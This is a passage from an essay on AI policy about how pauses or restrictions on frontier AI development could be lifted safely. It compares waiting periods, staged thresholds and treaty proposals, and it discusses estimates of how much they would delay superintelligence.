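Returning immediately to the old limit would be risky because algorithms would have improved during the ban. In the earlier example of a five-year ban, they became about a hundred times as efficient. If the old limit had been 10^26 operations, a run at that limit after the ban would be as effective as a run of 10^28 before it. Officials who wanted to start from the old level of capability would have to set the first limit at 10^24. If they then multiplied it by four every six months, it would pass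 10^26 after two years. Algorithms would keep improving during that time, so officials would also have to test what the models could do.

PauseAI also wants to stop relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, which would leave less of an overhang. It proposes approving some training runs during the pause if developers can assure their safety. Researchers could then learn from larger systems, and engineers would keep some of their skills. But every approved run is an exception that companies will try to widen.

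Lifting a restriction in stages can bring back endless postponement, because each stage gives opponents another chance to object. The law could make each new stage begin automatically unless the regulator published evidence against it. Officials would also need a quick way to return to the previous stage, though they could not recall a model that somebody had already stolen or released.

### Paying people to be ready

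A restriction is easier to reverse if somebody keeps paying the people needed to end it safely. When the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, it continued to fund its weapons laboratories and kept the Nevada test site ready to resume testing within two to three years. A government that halted frontier AI could fund safety researchers, inspectors, and engineers who work on permitted models.

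Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, much less than one of the largest data centres. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and easier hiring rules for technical staff.

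Inspectors whose jobs depend on a restriction have a reason to find it necessary, so the law could guarantee their pay for a year or two after the restriction ends. Teams that are subsidised to stay ready to resume training are also better able to cheat, as the Soviet Union showed when it quickly returned to nuclear testing in 1961. Inspectors would have to watch these teams most closely.

### What the current proposals say about ending

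Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The table compares it with the other main proposals.

| Proposal | End date | Test for lifting | Who decides | Burden of proof | Stages |
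|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named | On those who want to build it | None specified |
| PauseAI | None | "broad consensus", or "provably safe AI" | Governments, under a treaty | On those who want to resume | Some training runs approved during the pause |
| MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | None | AI development "no longer catastrophically dangerous" | A council that begins with the United States and China | On those who want to resume | Thresholds can change |
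| Amodei's legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days for each new model | None; the wait runs out | An agency that could "increase it substantially" | On nobody, unless the agency acts | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new model | None; the wait runs out | Anthropic | On nobody | None |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | None | "sufficient safeguards" at each threshold | Nobody named | On developers | Yes, at successive thresholds |

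Restrictions on the terms set by the Statement on Superintelligence and PauseAI are the most likely to remain after the danger has passed, because lifting them requires agreement that may never come. MIRI's treaty improves on these terms because the United States and China could adjust its thresholds without persuading every member, though either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

OpenAI's proposal has a useful structure but few details. Its limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy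 way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might show when a model had reached a threshold, but not whether it was safe to go further.

Both waiting periods apply separately to each new model and end without anyone having to declare the model safe. Amodei's version lets the agency lengthen the wait but does not mention a maximum, so a temporary delay could become indefinite. Requiring a new vote in Congress for any wait longer than, say, 180 days would prevent this. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security research. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

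### The easiest restrictions to end may do too little

A short wait avoids most of the problems of reversal, but it may not delay superintelligence enough to matter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two. Even if the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait beyond 60 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The required wait is probably longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay.

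Lifland gets similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland welcomes the waits, partly as practice, but thinks many years of slowdown are needed. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China.

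Häggström's cruder calculation is that Anthropic's 14-day waits would add 84 days in total if humanity were six generations of models away from losing control. He thinks a company in that position should stop without waiting for its competitors.

These criticisms are convincing if alignment needs years of work rather than a few months. Short waits are more useful if the main danger is that companies will overlook a fault in a new model that testers could find within weeks. They also let legislators try out enforcement before considering anything harder to undo.

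### Building the power to act before using it

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to impose it later. They think that transformative AI could arrive within ten years but that nobody can predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules. They also warn that regulatory regimes tend to be "stickier" than people expect.

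The radical part is the spending. They would have governments devote an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to preparation, because even a small chance of handling such a transition better would be worth it. They recommend:

- reports from frontier companies, outside audits, and protection for whistleblowers;
- government testing of models and better security against theft;
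- higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff;
- conditional rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, and definitions that regulators can update.

Their example of a definition that quickly became outdated is the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while a regulator could have updated its own definition much sooner.

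This approach would make restrictions easier to lift as well as to impose, since officials need the same tests and experts for both decisions. It would also reduce the chance that a frightened government passes a crude ban for lack of a better plan.

One objection is that preparation may come too late. Amodei wrote in June that policies meant to preserve options "are not enough", and that Congress can take years to act while AI changes completely. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If a government waited for clear evidence, a company might already have trained such a model. The government would then have to control how people used that model as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require more intrusive enforcement.

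The opposite worry is that officials will imagine a need for whatever powers they have. Bullock (2026) accepts that this may happen and says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians and leave broader emergency powers out of their recommendations. Their main measures gather information and build expertise, which are harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. But a government that adopted only those measures would still need legal authority to stop a dangerous training run. If it waited until an emergency to seek that authority, legislators would be writing the restriction and the terms for lifting it when they were most frightened.
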